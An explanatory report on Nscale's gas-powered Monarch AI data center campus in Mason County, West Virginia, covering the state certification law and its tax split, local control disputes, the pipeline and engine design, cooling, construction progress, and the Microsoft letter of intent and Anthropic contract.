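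The owner still pays property tax at the same rates as other businesses, along with any city business taxes and fees for services such as fire and police. It also pays for water, sewer and garbage collection under contracts filed with the Public Service Commission.

The West Virginia Department of Commerce's *West Virginia Responsible Data Center Development Plan* (2026) states that certification exempts no project from state or federal permits. Large water users must report their withdrawals, and plants that discharge wastewater must meet limits set by the Department of Environmental Protection. Monarch also needs an air permit from that department. The department's role as regulator is in some tension with House Bill 2014, which lists it among the agencies that may take action "in support of" certified projects.

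### Who gets the property tax

West Virginia property tax combines several levies. The regular levy is the basic rate. Excess levies are additional rates that local voters approve, often for schools, and bond levies pay off local debt. House Bill 2014 redirects only the regular levy, and only on the value that a data center adds to the property. Tax on the site's earlier value still goes to the usual local bodies.

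The redirected money goes into a fund, which the state divides by a fixed formula. The West Virginia Department of Commerce's *County-by-County Tax Distribution* gives the share of tax that enters the fund from each county. The table below applies those shares to $1 million of tax from a new data center in Mason County and in Tucker County, where another data center proposal has met opposition.

| Where $1 million of tax goes | Mason County | Tucker County |
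|---|---|---|
| School excess and bond levies | $388,000 | $0 |
| County excess and bond levies | $38,000 | $0 |
| Distribution fund | $574,000 | $1,000,000 |
| – of which state income tax cuts (50%) | $287,000 | $500,000 |
| – of which the host county (30%) | $172,200 | $300,000 |
| – of which all counties, by population (10%) | $57,400 | $100,000 |
| – of which infrastructure grants (5%) | $28,700 | $50,000 |
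| – of which the electric grid fund (5%) | $28,700 | $50,000 |
| **Total staying with the host county and its schools** | **$598,200** | **$300,000** |

Mason County would also get a little back from the money shared among all counties, probably less than $1,000.

Both sides of the argument tend to misstate how the revenue would be split. West Virginia Watch reported that all but 30% would go to the state, which is about right for Tucker County but not for Mason County, where roughly 60% would stay local. The Department of Commerce promises in its plan that half of all project revenue will go to income tax cuts, but in Mason County the income tax fund would get less than 29%.

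The Mason County figures may be wrong. They match Doddridge County's to two decimal places, so somebody may have copied one row into the other. But the fund's share in three counties near Mason (Cabell, Jackson and Putnam) is between 50% and 54%, so a corrected figure would probably not change the conclusion much.

A bigger uncertainty is how the law treats the power plant. The formula covers "data center property", which includes equipment used exclusively at a data center to power it. The law separately defines a microgrid generator's property but doesn't mention it in the formula. A court or the State Auditor could decide that the formula covers Monarch's power plant, or that the plant's tax goes to the county and schools in the ordinary way.

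The second reading could help the county less than it seems to. A company can sometimes replace its property tax with a negotiated payment, usually a smaller one. House Bill 2014 bans such deals for power plants in new microgrid districts, but Monarch is exempt from that ban. A second ban covers everything in the tax split, but it may not apply to Monarch's plant if the plant is outside the split.

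Critics also object to the formula itself. The West Virginia Center on Budget and Policy's *HB 2014 fact sheet* (2025) argues that the state constitution requires local property tax to pay for schools and local services, and estimates that two-thirds of the benefit from cutting the income tax would go to the top 20% of households. A tax split costs a county nothing if the data center would otherwise have gone to another state. That is a fair defense of the law for projects it attracted, but Fidelis chose Mason County, and planned data centers there, two years before House Bill 2014.

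### The claim to be first

When Nscale agreed to buy AIPCorp, House Speaker Roger Hanshaw called Monarch the first state-certified grid in the United States built specifically for AI (The Inter-Mountain, 2026). Cleanview, which tracks energy projects, makes a similar claim.

The title may be true, but it means little because West Virginia invented this kind of certification, so few sites elsewhere could claim it. The state also did not certify the site for AI, since the project was still a hydrogen plant in December 2022. Neither the 2022 law nor House Bill 2014 has a category for AI microgrids.

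Monarch would also not be the first AI data center to make its own power. Elon Musk's company xAI was running gas turbines at its Memphis data center in 2024. Hanshaw's "has been put together" was premature, because Monarch had no power plant in March 2026.

### Household electricity bills

Daniel Shapiro promised that Monarch would add capacity "without increasing rates or adding costs for existing utility customers", according to Construction Digital's *How Caterpillar is Powering West Virginia AI Campus*. The idea is that the utility doesn't have to build power plants or lines for a data center that takes nothing from the public grid, so it has no such costs to pass on to households.

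The law supports this part of the promise by barring any cost of the generation, transmission or distribution facilities that serve a microgrid district from being passed on to utility customers. The ban covers the costs of construction, operation and spare capacity, and it also applies to older districts like Monarch.

How well it works depends on whether Monarch connects to the grid. Cleanview says it won't, but Shapiro said in the same statement about rates that the project would support "long-term grid reliability". An isolated plant could do that only by not adding demand to the grid. The law permits a connection, and Monarch's owner might want one later for backup or to sell surplus power.

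Backup power is the riskier of the two for households. A utility that promises to supply Monarch when its engines fail has to keep plants and lines ready for a huge demand that may almost never come. If it charges too little for that promise, its other customers pay the difference, whatever the law intends. For newer districts, the Public Service Commission sets the terms if the two sides can't agree, and the utility may cut off any demand that a backup contract doesn't cover. It is unclear whether Monarch could use this procedure, because the 2025 rules on backup contracts do not apply to older districts.

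Surplus sales are less worrying. If 2 gigawatts of generators ran all year, the 10% limit would allow about 1.75 million megawatt-hours of exports, roughly what 165,000 American homes use in a year. The added supply should lower wholesale prices slightly, if it affects them at all. The owner would have to pay for the grid connection.

The law doesn't address gas prices. At typical engine efficiency, 2 gigawatts running constantly would burn around 0.4 billion cubic feet of gas a day, a bit more than 1% of what the Appalachian gas fields produce. Running 8 gigawatts would take almost 5%. Higher gas prices would raise households' heating bills, and also their electricity bills where gas plants set the wholesale price. The first stage of Monarch alone would probably have little effect on prices, but dozens of campuses following the same plan could raise them substantially, and no single developer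 would be responsible for the increase.

Shapiro's promise is therefore believable for the direct costs of an off-grid campus, but it does not cover the cost of fuel or data centers that use the grid. Emmett Pepper of Energy Efficient West Virginia pointed out that the utility FirstEnergy wanted to start charging customers for a $2.5 billion power plant intended for data centers, as Young reported in *State Leaders Unveil Data Center Development Plan; Some Skeptical*. House Bill 2014's ban on passing on costs applies to microgrid districts, so a certified data center that buys ordinary utility power can avoid local zoning without its neighbors getting that protection.

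### The argument over local control

Rick Handley, president of the Mason County Commission, is not against data centers and appreciates what Nscale has given the community, but objects that the county has no control over where data centers go or how many come. "And we can't do anything," Handley told Johnson (2026), in *Morrisey's data center plan promises communities a voice in the process*.

In September the Putnam County Commission adopted a resolution that data centers should pay for their own utilities, protect water and limit light and noise. The resolution can state expectations, but House Bill 2014 bars counties from restricting certified projects by resolution or ordinance. Jordan Charbonneau, who lives in Putnam County on the planned route of Monarch's gas pipeline, welcomed the resolution but doubted that it would mean anything under the state law, as Johnson (2026) reported in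 *Data center construction continues despite local pushback*. The campus is in Mason County, so that county's commission would not answer to her even if it had full zoning powers.

The Morrisey administration replied most fully in the plan of August 11, 2026. It argues that before House Bill 2014, more than 50 of the state's 55 counties had no way to approve or deny a large data center, so the law created oversight where there had been almost none. The administration also promises an advisory council, with members from local government and conservation groups, to recommend standards for noise and for distance from homes and schools.

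The first argument is partly right, since a county without zoning had no zoning rule to lose. But it could no longer adopt one when a project arrived, which is when most places would think of doing so.

The Secretary must certify any data center project that meets the definition, so the plan goes too far when it claims that the state can reject projects whose costs outweigh their benefits. That claim is plausible for a new microgrid district. The accompanying rules call for evidence of financing, a list of unreasonable burdens on nearby property and a plan to reduce them, but it is doubtful that the Secretary could refuse a data center over a bad answer, because under the law the state "shall" certify it. The same doubt applies to the plan's new condition that developers follow President Trump's Ratepayer Protection Pledge, under which they pay for the power and grid equipment they need.

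The advisory council can only recommend standards. Even if the Department of Commerce adopts them, they may not apply to Monarch, which was already certified and under construction when the plan came out.

### New rules, failed bills and a lawsuit

The state released draft certification rules in November 2025, and the Legislature approved rules in its 2026 session. House Bill 2014 already kept microgrid letters of intent confidential and let data center developers mark business information as confidential. The rule that lawmakers advanced extended that confidentiality to entire petitions for data center certification, according to Mountain Media.

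Attempts to loosen the state's control failed. One bill before the West Virginia Legislature would have given host counties 80% of the redirected tax, and another, which BillTrack50 summarizes, would have restored local ordinances. Two Republican lawmakers, Dillon and Anders, also proposed public reporting, limits on water use, protection against rate increases and a 500-foot buffer around data centers. Other House Republicans replied that no developer would come to West Virginia under those rules, News From The States reported. That seems exaggerated, at least for the buffer, since a 2,000-acre site has room for 500 feet of empty land.

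House Bill 2014 now faces a challenge in court. In July 2026, residents of Warwood, a neighborhood of Wheeling, sued to stop a data center at a former foundry, arguing in part that the law is unconstitutional. On July 31, Attorney General J.B. McCuskey asked to join the case to defend the law, according to The Intelligencer's *Attorney General Intervenes in Suit Against Warwood Data Center Project* (2026).

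The developer has asked the court to dismiss the suit. In mid-October Judge David Sims refused the residents more time to gather evidence, called their claims of harm speculative and gave them until October 28 to answer the motion, according to The Intelligencer's *Silicon Foundation Moves to Dismiss Lawsuit Over Data Center Project* (2026). This is an early setback for the residents, but it doesn't decide the constitutional question.

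Monarch is not part of the case. A ruling by a county judge in Wheeling would not settle the law for Mason County, but an appeal could reach the state's highest court. If that court struck down only the ban on local rules, Mason County could try to regulate noise and lighting at the campus. If it struck down the whole act, Monarch might keep its 2022 certification but lose the legal basis for using gas under that certification.

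## How the campus is meant to generate its electricity

The state's certification allows Nscale to burn gas at Monarch, but the campus will have no electricity until the equipment to generate and deliver it is working. A pipeline has to bring gas from the Marcellus Shale. Hundreds of engines will burn the gas to turn generators, and batteries will even out the supply. Cables will carry the electricity to three data center buildings, where the computers will turn nearly all of it into heat that fans will blow outdoors.

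Much of the public information about this design comes from the application that Nscale's subsidiary Monarch Cloud Campus LLC sent to the state on April 20, 2026. The fullest account of it is *Microsoft's Monarch Option* by Measured AI, a publication that covers data centers and their power supply.

### The gas and the Prosperity Line

The Prosperity Line, a 24-inch pipeline, would run 30 miles north from Putnam County to the plant, roughly following the Ohio River. On March 3 Hope Gas (2026), a utility with about 140,000 customers in West Virginia, announced that it would invest $250 million in the pipeline and operate it. The utility planned to start construction in April and finish by the end of the year.

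Hope's role partly explains who controls the line, which AIPCorp's announcement had left unclear. But Measured AI found that the state's permit file lists Monarch Cloud Campus as the applicant and M2 WV Midstream, an AIPCorp affiliate, as the company behind the facility. AIPCorp may have started the paperwork before Hope joined.

Hope wants to use the pipeline to supply Monarch as well as the metals company Felman Alloys, projects by Babcock & Wilcox, and homes and small businesses in the area.

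Nobody has announced where the Prosperity Line will get its gas. According to Measured AI, the most likely source is Mountaineer XPress, an interstate pipeline that can carry about 2.66 billion cubic feet a day. This is a reasonable guess, since the West Virginia Department of Environmental Protection (WVDEP) approved a route for the pipeline that crosses Mason and Putnam counties. However, other companies have reserved about 98% of its capacity. The remaining 2% would supply only about an eighth of what a 2-gigawatt plant needs, so Nscale would have to take over another company's reservation or buy from a gas producer that already has one.

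The pipeline's schedule looks too optimistic. Hope wanted to start building in April, but the state was still reviewing the construction permit on June 16, according to Marcellus Drilling News' *WV DEP Reviews Gas Pipe Permits for Data Center in Mason County* (2026). Measured AI says construction began in April but also lists the permit as pending, so any work that spring was probably preparatory.

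Hope's previous big pipeline, also 30 miles long, took much longer. Marcellus Drilling News' *M-U Gas Begins Flowing Through WV’s Morgantown Connector Pipeline* reports that in September 2023 Hope asked state regulators for permission to build it. Hope Gas' *Expanding Energy Access* gave the winter of 2025 as the target for completing it, more than two years later. Some of that time went on approvals that the Prosperity Line may not need. Still, finishing the new line within ten months of announcing it would be very fast, and there appears to be no public report that it was complete by early December.

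### How much gas the plant would burn

A generator's heat rate is the fuel energy it needs to make one kilowatt-hour of electricity. Americans measure this energy in British thermal units (Btu). A lower heat rate means a more efficient generator.

The permit figures give a rough upper estimate of the main engines' heat rate, which is the fuel energy they use per kilowatt-hour of electricity. Measured AI reports that the plant could emit up to 11 million tons of greenhouse gases a year, with the main engines running for 8,725 hours. Burning gas produces about 117 pounds of carbon dioxide per million Btu. If all the emissions were carbon dioxide from the main engines, their heat rate would be about 10,000 Btu per kilowatt-hour. The true figure should be lower, because the total also includes methane that passes through the engines unburned. Gas engines of this kind typically need around 9,000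 Btu per kilowatt-hour.

| Electricity output | Gas per day at 9,000 Btu | Gas per day at 10,000 Btu |
|---|---|---|
| 1.8 gigawatts (first-phase peak demand) | 0.37 billion cubic feet | 0.42 billion cubic feet |
| 2 gigawatts | 0.42 billion cubic feet | 0.46 billion cubic feet |
| 8 gigawatts | 1.67 billion cubic feet | 1.85 billion cubic feet |

Measured AI estimates that the first phase will use 0.3 to 0.4 billion cubic feet of gas a day. The lower figure is too low for a plant near full output, since at 2 gigawatts it would require a heat rate of about 6,500 Btu per kilowatt-hour, which only the best large turbine plants achieve. But it could be right for an average day if the computers are often idle.

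Hope has not published the Prosperity Line's capacity. The permit file lists a gas pressure at the plant of about 1,200 to 1,400 pounds per square inch. At such pressures, a standard flow formula suggests that a 24-inch pipe of this length could carry at least 0.5 billion cubic feet a day, or perhaps 0.8 billion if Hope let the pressure fall further along the way. That is enough for the first phase, with some left for other customers, but much too little for 8 gigawatts.

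The permit also covers a 30-inch pipe. Measured AI thinks one of the two pipes will feed the other, in which case the narrower pipe limits how much they can carry. If they instead ran side by side for the whole distance, together they might carry enough for 8 gigawatts.

Mountaineer XPress could also become a bottleneck. The first 2 gigawatts would use about 16% of the pipeline's capacity, and 8 gigawatts would use more than 60%. Other companies now hold nearly all of that capacity.

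Relying on one pipeline is also a risk to the power supply. AIPCorp advertised access to several pipelines, but the Prosperity Line is the only one with a published route, builder and schedule. If gas stopped entering at the far end, the gas already in the pipe could run the campus for roughly two and a half hours. If the pipe broke near the plant, the engines would stop much sooner. Spare engines would not help, because they need the same gas.

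### The engine count

When the gas arrives, three stations will lower its pressure to under 150 pounds per square inch for the engines. Gas cools sharply as it expands, so six heaters will warm it first.

Newspapers reported that the campus would have 984 gas and diesel engines, while other accounts give 864. Both numbers describe the same application, but the smaller one counts only the gas engines that make the campus's everyday power. Ross (2026), in *Point Pleasant data center*, explained that the other 120 machines are for uses such as emergency power, pumping water in a fire and heating the fuel gas. Six of them burn gas and the rest burn diesel.

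So most of the other machines are diesel backups, but not all. The six gas burners are almost certainly the heaters, which aren't engines at all. Measured AI's itemized list also doesn't quite match the newspaper total:

| Machines | Measured AI | Ross |
|---|---|---|
| Gas engines for everyday power | 864 | 864 |
| Large Caterpillar diesel generators | 48 | Not itemized |
| Smaller Generac diesel generators | 12 | Not itemized |
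| Diesel fire-pump engines | 6 | Not itemized |
| All diesel machines | 66 | 114 |
| Gas heaters | 6 | 6 |
| **Total** | **936** | **984** |

The gap of 48 equals the number of large Caterpillar diesels. The 984 total may include them twice, or Measured AI's list may have only half of them.

Either way, the diesels could not keep the computers running. If the large ones produce about 4 megawatts each, which is typical for the model, all the diesel generators would make about 200 megawatts, or 11% of the campus's peak demand. With twice as many large ones, the diesels would still cover less than a quarter of it. They are probably there to power pumps, controls and safety systems, and to help restart the gas engines after a complete shutdown.

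### How much power is in reserve

Dividing 2,000 megawatts by 864 engines gives about 2.3 megawatts each. The engine in the application, Caterpillar's G3520K, drives a 2.5-megawatt generator. Ross gives the engine's power as 3,513 horsepower, or about 2.6 megawatts. The difference of a few percent is plausible for losses in the generator.

At full output, the 864 engines would make 2,160 megawatts. The application puts the campus's peak demand at about 1,800 megawatts, which 720 engines could supply, leaving 144 in reserve. The 2-gigawatt figure used in marketing refers to the plant's size.

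The engines are arranged in 12 groups of 72, called power nodes, and each node supplies one wing of a building. A wing needs up to 150 megawatts, the output of 60 engines, so every node has 12 spares. Each node's engines are split among eight halls of nine, so if a fire disabled a whole hall, the wing would still have three more engines than it needed.

Whether 12 spares are enough depends mostly on maintenance. A node would fall short of its wing's demand for about half an hour a year if each engine were out of service 5% of the time, failures were unrelated, and the wing always ran at its peak. If each engine were out 8% of the time, the shortfall would rise to nearly 40 hours a year. Links between neighboring nodes, which the plans appear to include, would reduce the shortfall in both cases.

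The engines that AIPCorp ordered in January may not be the ones in the application. Cleanview's *Monarch Compute Campus* names the ordered model as the 16-cylinder G3516, while the application lists the 20-cylinder G3520K. Nscale may have changed the order after buying AIPCorp, since its announcement mentions only the G3500 series, which includes both models. It is also unclear whether the order covers all 864 engines. An order of exactly 2 gigawatts would be 800 of the larger model, but the companies may have rounded the total.

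### Why not use large turbines?

Most big gas power plants use a few large turbines, each producing hundreds of megawatts. These turbines are more efficient at full power than Monarch's engines, especially when their exhaust heat also drives a steam turbine. The best plants need about 6,500 Btu per kilowatt-hour, so Monarch's engines would burn nearly 40% more gas for the same electricity. The engines would also need a lot of maintenance, since 864 engines with 20 cylinders each have 17,280 cylinders in total.

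The main argument for engines is that Nscale can get them sooner than large turbines, which buyers have been waiting years to receive. Caterpillar is due to deliver the last of Monarch's engines in August 2027, about 19 months after the order. Nscale can also start the first nodes while installing the others.

A plant built from many small machines needs less spare capacity to cover a failure. Five 400-megawatt turbines could meet a peak of 1,800 megawatts, but if one failed, the other four would be 200 megawatts short. Nscale would need a sixth turbine to cover that failure, making the plant a third larger than its peak demand. The 864 engines exceed the peak by only 20%, yet Monarch could lose 144 of them and still meet it. This margin matters more because the plant would have no grid to back it up.

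Engines also waste less fuel when demand is low. If the computers need only half the power, Nscale can switch off half the engines and run the rest near their most efficient output. A large turbine has to reduce its output instead, which makes it burn more gas per kilowatt-hour.

Cleanview quotes AIPCorp's claim that the G3516 generator goes from zero to full load in about seven seconds, though the larger G3520K may differ.

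### Batteries and the jumps in demand

A seven-second response is still too slow to follow the power swings of AI training. Thousands of GPUs work on the same calculation, then pause to exchange results. Their power use falls during the pause and jumps when they resume. *Measured AI* puts these swings at 10 to 20 megawatts, several times a second.

A 20-megawatt swing in demand equals the full output of eight engines. It would hardly matter on the public grid, where many heavy generators share the change. On Monarch's small grid, a sudden rise in demand slows the engines slightly until they can burn more gas, and a sudden fall speeds them up. Large or repeated changes in speed can wear out equipment or make safety devices disconnect it.

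Batteries can absorb the swings because their electronics react in thousandths of a second. The batteries charge when the GPUs pause and discharge when the GPUs resume, so the load on the engines stays nearly steady.

The batteries can also fill in while spare engines start. Supplying the whole campus for seven seconds would take only about 3.5 megawatt-hours, roughly what 60 electric cars store. But the batteries would have to deliver 1,800 megawatts at once, which takes a much bigger installation than the energy alone would suggest. Running the campus for an hour without gas would take 1,800 megawatt-hours, which would require a very large battery plant. Nscale hasn't published the batteries' size, so it is unclear whether they can do more than smooth the load and cover brief failures.

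The air permit application rules out a connection to the local grid, so the campus will at first have no backup supply from outside. Nscale (2026) said its design allows for a later connection, but mentioned using it only to export power.

### From the engines to the chips

Each building is shaped like an H, with four wings around a central core, and has about 1.7 million square feet of space. One will stand on the runway of the former Mason County Airport. The H shape keeps the computers close to the network equipment in the core, which is useful because the fastest copper links between GPUs work only over short distances. It also lets Nscale open each wing as soon as its power node is running.

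Switchgear, the large switches and circuit breakers between the generators and the wings, has to isolate a fault before it spreads. The president of Powell Industries, which makes switchgear, visited the Point Pleasant area in April with the chief executives of Caterpillar and Babcock & Wilcox. The visit suggests Powell has a part in the project but doesn't prove that it has received an order.

The generators make alternating current, but computer chips run on direct current, so other equipment has to convert it. The new Nvidia racks make this harder because each needs 180 to 220 kilowatts, compared with 120 to 140 for the previous generation. Data center designers are therefore moving to 800-volt direct current. A higher voltage delivers the same power with less current and thinner cables. Measured AI estimates that the 1.35 gigawatts planned for computing would supply about 6,000 to 7,500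 racks, or 430,000 to 540,000 GPUs.

### Cooling and water

The racks are too hot to cool with air alone. Liquid will carry heat from the chips to a chilled-water system, which will pass it to dry coolers outside. Like a car radiator, these coolers use fans to blow air over closed pipes with water flowing through them. The engines will also have dry radiators.

Many data centers cool by evaporation, which takes less electricity than a closed system but consumes water. Removing 1.35 gigawatts of heat this way would use nearly 13 million gallons a day. A closed system needs water mainly for the initial fill, plus a little to replace losses, so Nscale's promise of low water use is believable.

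Nscale has worded its promise about water use in several ways. In April, *AI data center aims for 2027 launch, 700 permanent jobs* (Hamilton, 2026) reported that Monarch would use about as much water as a small hospital, and quoted Shapiro saying that Nscale would "minimize" its use of municipal water. Nscale has since promised not to use the county's drinking water for cooling. Cleanview writes that cooling water would come from the Ohio River. These statements could all be true if Nscale fills the cooling pipes with river water and uses municipal water only for purposes such as sinks and toilets. Nscale should publish an expected annual volume, which would be easier to check than a comparison with a hospital.

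The campus's dry coolers save water but increase its demand for electricity. Computing accounts for 1.35 gigawatts of the 1.8-gigawatt peak, which leaves a quarter for cooling and everything else. In an interview for *Construction ‘weeks away,’ Mason County data center operational in early 2027* (Ross, 2026), Shapiro gave a similar figure of about 30% for cooling alone. Demand will probably be highest on hot summer afternoons, because dry coolers work poorly when the air is warm. Heat can also reduce an engine's output, so the plant may have the fewest spare engines when demand is highest.

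### Progress by December 2026

In March, the state approved an 80.8-acre pad for the power plant. Crews began preparing the site in April, and Cleanview confirmed the clearing from satellite images.

There appear to have been no public reports of buildings going up or the first engines arriving since Jenkins described the earthwork in September. Caterpillar was due to begin deliveries that month, so it may have delivered some engines without an announcement, or it could be storing them elsewhere until the site is ready.

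Nscale's dates for starting up have varied a lot, sometimes within two days:

| Date in 2026 | Source | Expected start |
|---|---|---|
| January 28 | AIPCorp and Caterpillar | 2 gigawatts in 2027 |
| March 17 | Nscale | First computing in late 2027; 2 gigawatts of power by the first half of 2028 |
| April 7 | Hamilton | Operating by the second half of 2027 |
| April 8 | Ross's interview with Shapiro | About 2 gigawatts of power in early 2027 |
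| August 28 | Sævold | Operating from late 2027 |

Shapiro's date of early 2027 did not fit the engine order. If deliveries were steady, Caterpillar would have delivered only about 40% of the engines by the end of January 2027. Shapiro may have meant only the first engines, but Ross reported the date as applying to 2 gigawatts.

The late-2027 date has been more stable. Nscale gave it in its March announcement, and Sævold (2026) still gave it in August in *Aker-selskap bygger gigantdatasenter i USA med eget gasskraftverk for 640 mrd*. Nscale does not appear to have publicly changed its target of 2 gigawatts by the first half of 2028 either. That target leaves up to ten months after the last engine delivery for installation and testing, which seems achievable if the gas and the permits arrive in time.

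The air permit may be the tightest constraint. Federal rules generally prevent a company from building a major new source of air pollution without a permit, though it can usually clear and level the land first. Morgan King of West Virginia Citizen Action told Ross that once the state accepts an application as complete, it has 90 days to decide whether to issue a draft permit, and the public then has 30 days to comment. If the state had accepted Monarch's application on the day it arrived, those steps could have ended in mid-August.

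In late November, *NSR Permit Applications*, WVDEP's page for current air permit applications, still listed Monarch under popular searches. This is only weak evidence that the permit was still pending, because the listing gave no comment deadline or decision, and the department's promise to remove issued permits covers only a separate list of open applications.

### From 2 to 8 gigawatts

The engine order and the air permit application cover only the first phase. The other 6 gigawatts have a target date of 2031 but no announced engine order, and Shapiro told Ross in April that there was no timeline for the second phase. The stated final size has also varied. In January, Marcellus Drilling News' *Huge New Data Center Coming to Mason County, WV* gave it as 10 gigawatts.

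Eight gigawatts is about half of what all the power plants in West Virginia generate, which is roughly 16 gigawatts according to West Virginia Public Broadcasting's *Utility Scale Microgrid Coming To Mason County*. Monarch would need about 3,450 engines to reach that capacity, if it used the same engines and the same share of spares as in the first phase. Caterpillar plans to deliver the first 2 gigawatts within a year, and at that rate the remaining 6 would take three more years. Deliveries for the later phases would have to begin by about 2028 to meet the target, and Nscale would have to order well before that.

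Shapiro expected 6.7 of the 8 gigawatts, or 84%, to go to computing, compared with about 68% in the first phase. To reach 84%, Nscale would have to halve the share that goes to cooling, other uses and spare capacity. Better chips and cooling could provide some of the savings, but having fewer spare engines would make the plant less reliable.

Space could also be a problem. The air permit application covers about 1,100 of the 2,250 acres that Nscale advertises, but only a quarter of the planned power. Unless part of those 1,100 acres is reserved for later phases, Nscale would have to fit the other three quarters of the generation, and the computers that use it, on the remaining land. It might do that by packing the engines more tightly or by switching to large turbines, if it can get them by then.

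## The customers: Microsoft's letter of intent and Anthropic's contract

Nscale has found two customers for Monarch but has probably lost one of them. In March 2026 Microsoft signed a letter of intent for all the computing capacity in the first phase, but it reportedly withdrew over the summer. In August Anthropic agreed to rent about a third of that capacity. This agreement is binding, but Anthropic can end it if Nscale fails to raise the money or to start on time.

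### Microsoft's letter of intent

Under the letter, Nscale would provide Microsoft with up to 1.35 gigawatts of computing, in stages from late 2027. Aker put this at around 430,000 Vera Rubin GPUs.

Nscale described a deal that combined a multi-year computing contract with a longer lease on the data center. Under the contract, Nscale would own the chips and Microsoft would pay to use them. The combination makes sense because chips age much faster than buildings. Measured AI puts the life of a GPU at around four years, after which Microsoft could have had newer chips in the same halls.

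Measured AI compares the letter to an option, because Microsoft could take the capacity if it still wanted it, while Nscale and its lenders carried the risk of building it. In a cautious statement, Jon Tinter, Microsoft's president of business development, called the collaboration "an important step" but mentioned no amount of computing or date. Amazon, Meta and Fluidstack, another developer of AI data centers, had reportedly looked at Monarch before Nscale bought it, but none made a deal.

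Renting also had an advantage in carbon accounting. Companies report emissions from their own operations separately from their suppliers' emissions. Measured AI calculated that Monarch's power plant could emit about 77 times as much greenhouse gas in a year as Microsoft's direct operations did in its 2024 financial year. Because Nscale would own the plant, Microsoft could report its share of the emissions as supplier emissions. But Microsoft's pledge to remove more carbon than it emits also covers its suppliers.

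### How much power each GPU needs

Dividing 1.35 gigawatts by 430,000 GPUs gives about 3.1 kilowatts per GPU, compared with 2.3 at the Texas campus, which uses the previous generation of chips.

The GPU uses only part of that. A Vera Rubin rack also holds 36 general-purpose processors, memory, the switches that connect the GPUs and the equipment that converts the power. A rack of 72 GPUs draws 180 to 220 kilowatts in total, or 2.5 to 3.1 kilowatts per GPU. The remaining power has to cover storage, the network between racks and losses in the cables. If every rack drew 220 kilowatts, almost nothing would be left, so Nscale probably expects the average rack to use less.

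Measured AI counts cooling in the 1.35 gigawatts, but most of the power for cooling must be part of the rest of the campus's 1.8-gigawatt peak demand.

| What the figure includes | Total for 430,000 GPUs | Per GPU |
|---|---|---|
| Racks only | 1.08 to 1.31 gigawatts | 2.5 to 3.1 kilowatts |
| All computing in Microsoft's letter | 1.35 gigawatts | 3.1 kilowatts |
| Computing, cooling and other uses at peak | 1.8 gigawatts | 4.2 kilowatts |
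| All gas generators, including spares | 2.16 gigawatts | 5.0 kilowatts |

Nscale therefore has to install about 5 kilowatts of generators for every GPU it rents out at Monarch.

### Microsoft walks away

*Google and Microsoft were in talks for Nscale compute deal* (Capelouto, 2026) reported that Microsoft had walked away over the summer, while it was reviewing its data centers and its reliance on on-site power generation. It said Google had also been in talks, which failed after Google reviewed its computing needs and spending. A few days before that report, in late August, Data Centre Review's *Nscale reportedly targeting $3bn US IPO* had still cited Microsoft's letter of intent as part of the case for investing in Nscale.

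Capelouto's account relies on one unnamed person. Microsoft declined to comment and Google did not respond. The Next Web's *AI cloud firm Nscale seeking $3.5B in pre-IPO financing* (2026) also reports that both companies had passed on the deal that Anthropic took, though its source may be the same person.

Nscale's later sale of the first building to Anthropic is better evidence, because Microsoft's letter covered the computing in all three first-phase buildings. Microsoft could in theory still take the other two. But if it left partly because of the on-site power, that reason applies to the whole campus, since Monarch will have no other supply. Neither Microsoft nor Nscale appears to have formally announced the end of the letter, but they had little need to, because a non-binding letter can simply lapse.

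### Where Microsoft's signed contracts are

Microsoft is still one of Nscale's two largest customers. Its contracts are worth about $43.8 billion and run until 2033, according to *AI数据中心“新贵”Nscale IPO*, 李's Chinese summary of Bloomberg's reporting on the S-1. The Microsoft contracts that Nscale and the press have described are all for sites other than Monarch.

European Business Magazine's *Nscale Strikes $14 Billion Microsoft Deal as It Pushes Toward an IPO* covers the Texas and Portugal agreements and the first Norway agreement. Bloomberg's *Microsoft Takes Over Stargate Norway Data Center From OpenAI* (2026) reports that in April Microsoft rented 30,000 more chips in Norway, at a site originally meant for OpenAI. Data Centre Review describes a later and larger order for Portugal.

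| Site | GPUs for Microsoft | Generation |
|---|---|---|
| Texas | About 104,000 | GB300 |
| Portugal, first agreement | 12,600 | GB300 |
| Portugal, later agreement | More than 66,000 | Rubin |
| Narvik, Norway, first agreement | 52,000 | GB300 |
| Narvik, Norway, later agreement | 30,000 | Vera Rubin |
| Loughton, England | 23,040 | GB300 |
| **Total** | **About 288,000** | |

Microsoft has since pulled out of Loughton.

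Microsoft almost certainly had no binding contract for the capacity in its letter. In August, before the Anthropic deal, Nscale reported a total of nearly 289,000 active and contracted GPUs. A binding contract for 430,000 GPUs at Monarch would have exceeded that total by itself. The agreements in the table account for almost all of the total, though the match must be partly coincidence, since Nscale has other customers and some of the figures are rounded. Measured AI also treated the letter as separate from Microsoft's existing commitments, which it put at about $46 billion.

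Most of Microsoft's chips are GB300s, the generation before Vera Rubin, but about a third are Rubin chips. Microsoft's reason for leaving Monarch was therefore not that it had no use for the new chips.

### Anthropic's contract

Bloomberg and CNBC reported the Anthropic deal on August 26, and Nscale told Kobie that it could not confirm the details. According to Data Centre Review's *Anthropic reportedly behind Nscale’s $45bn AI compute contract*, Aker confirmed in a regulatory notice that Nscale had signed a contract worth about $45 billion for Monarch, but did not name the customer. The S-1 of September 18 identified the customer as Anthropic. Deutscher (2026), in *Data center builder Nscale files for IPO after multibillion-dollar Anthropic deal*, put the price at $44.6 billion for about 460 megawatts.

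The $44.6 billion is a maximum. EconoTimes' *Bloomberg Reports Anthropic, Nscale Talks on Second Computing Deal* (2026) describes it as the potential payments under four contracts. The payments depend on Nscale delivering the computing capacity and keeping it available. Under one contract, they also depend on the customer accepting the capacity, which normally means testing it before payments start.

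Press reports on the deal mention no prepayment. Payment on delivery suggests little or no prepayment, so Nscale would have to build the data center and buy the chips before it received most of Anthropic's money.

Anthropic is to get the first of the three buildings. Channel Insider's *Anthropic Inks $45B Cloud Computing Deal With Nscale Ahead of IPO* gives late 2027 as the expected start, which agrees with Kobie's report and Nscale's schedule. By then Nscale needs only the engines that serve that building, a third of the total.

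If Anthropic's chips each use as much power as those in Microsoft's letter, 460 megawatts would power about 147,000 GPUs. Nscale's total of active and contracted GPUs rose by about 172,000 between August and the September filing, so the increase is large enough that it could include them.

At that number, Anthropic would pay about $304,000 per GPU over the six years, or $5.80 an hour. Microsoft agreed to pay up to $14 billion for 116,600 GPUs in Texas and Portugal and $6.2 billion for 52,000 in Norway, or about $120,000 per GPU in both cases. The Monarch chips are a newer and more powerful generation, and Microsoft's contracts may be shorter, so Anthropic is not necessarily getting a worse deal. But the price suggests that Anthropic was short of computing power. The contract's length is also good for Nscale, because if GPUs last about four years, Anthropic has agreed to keep paying for them,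 or for their replacements, for two more.

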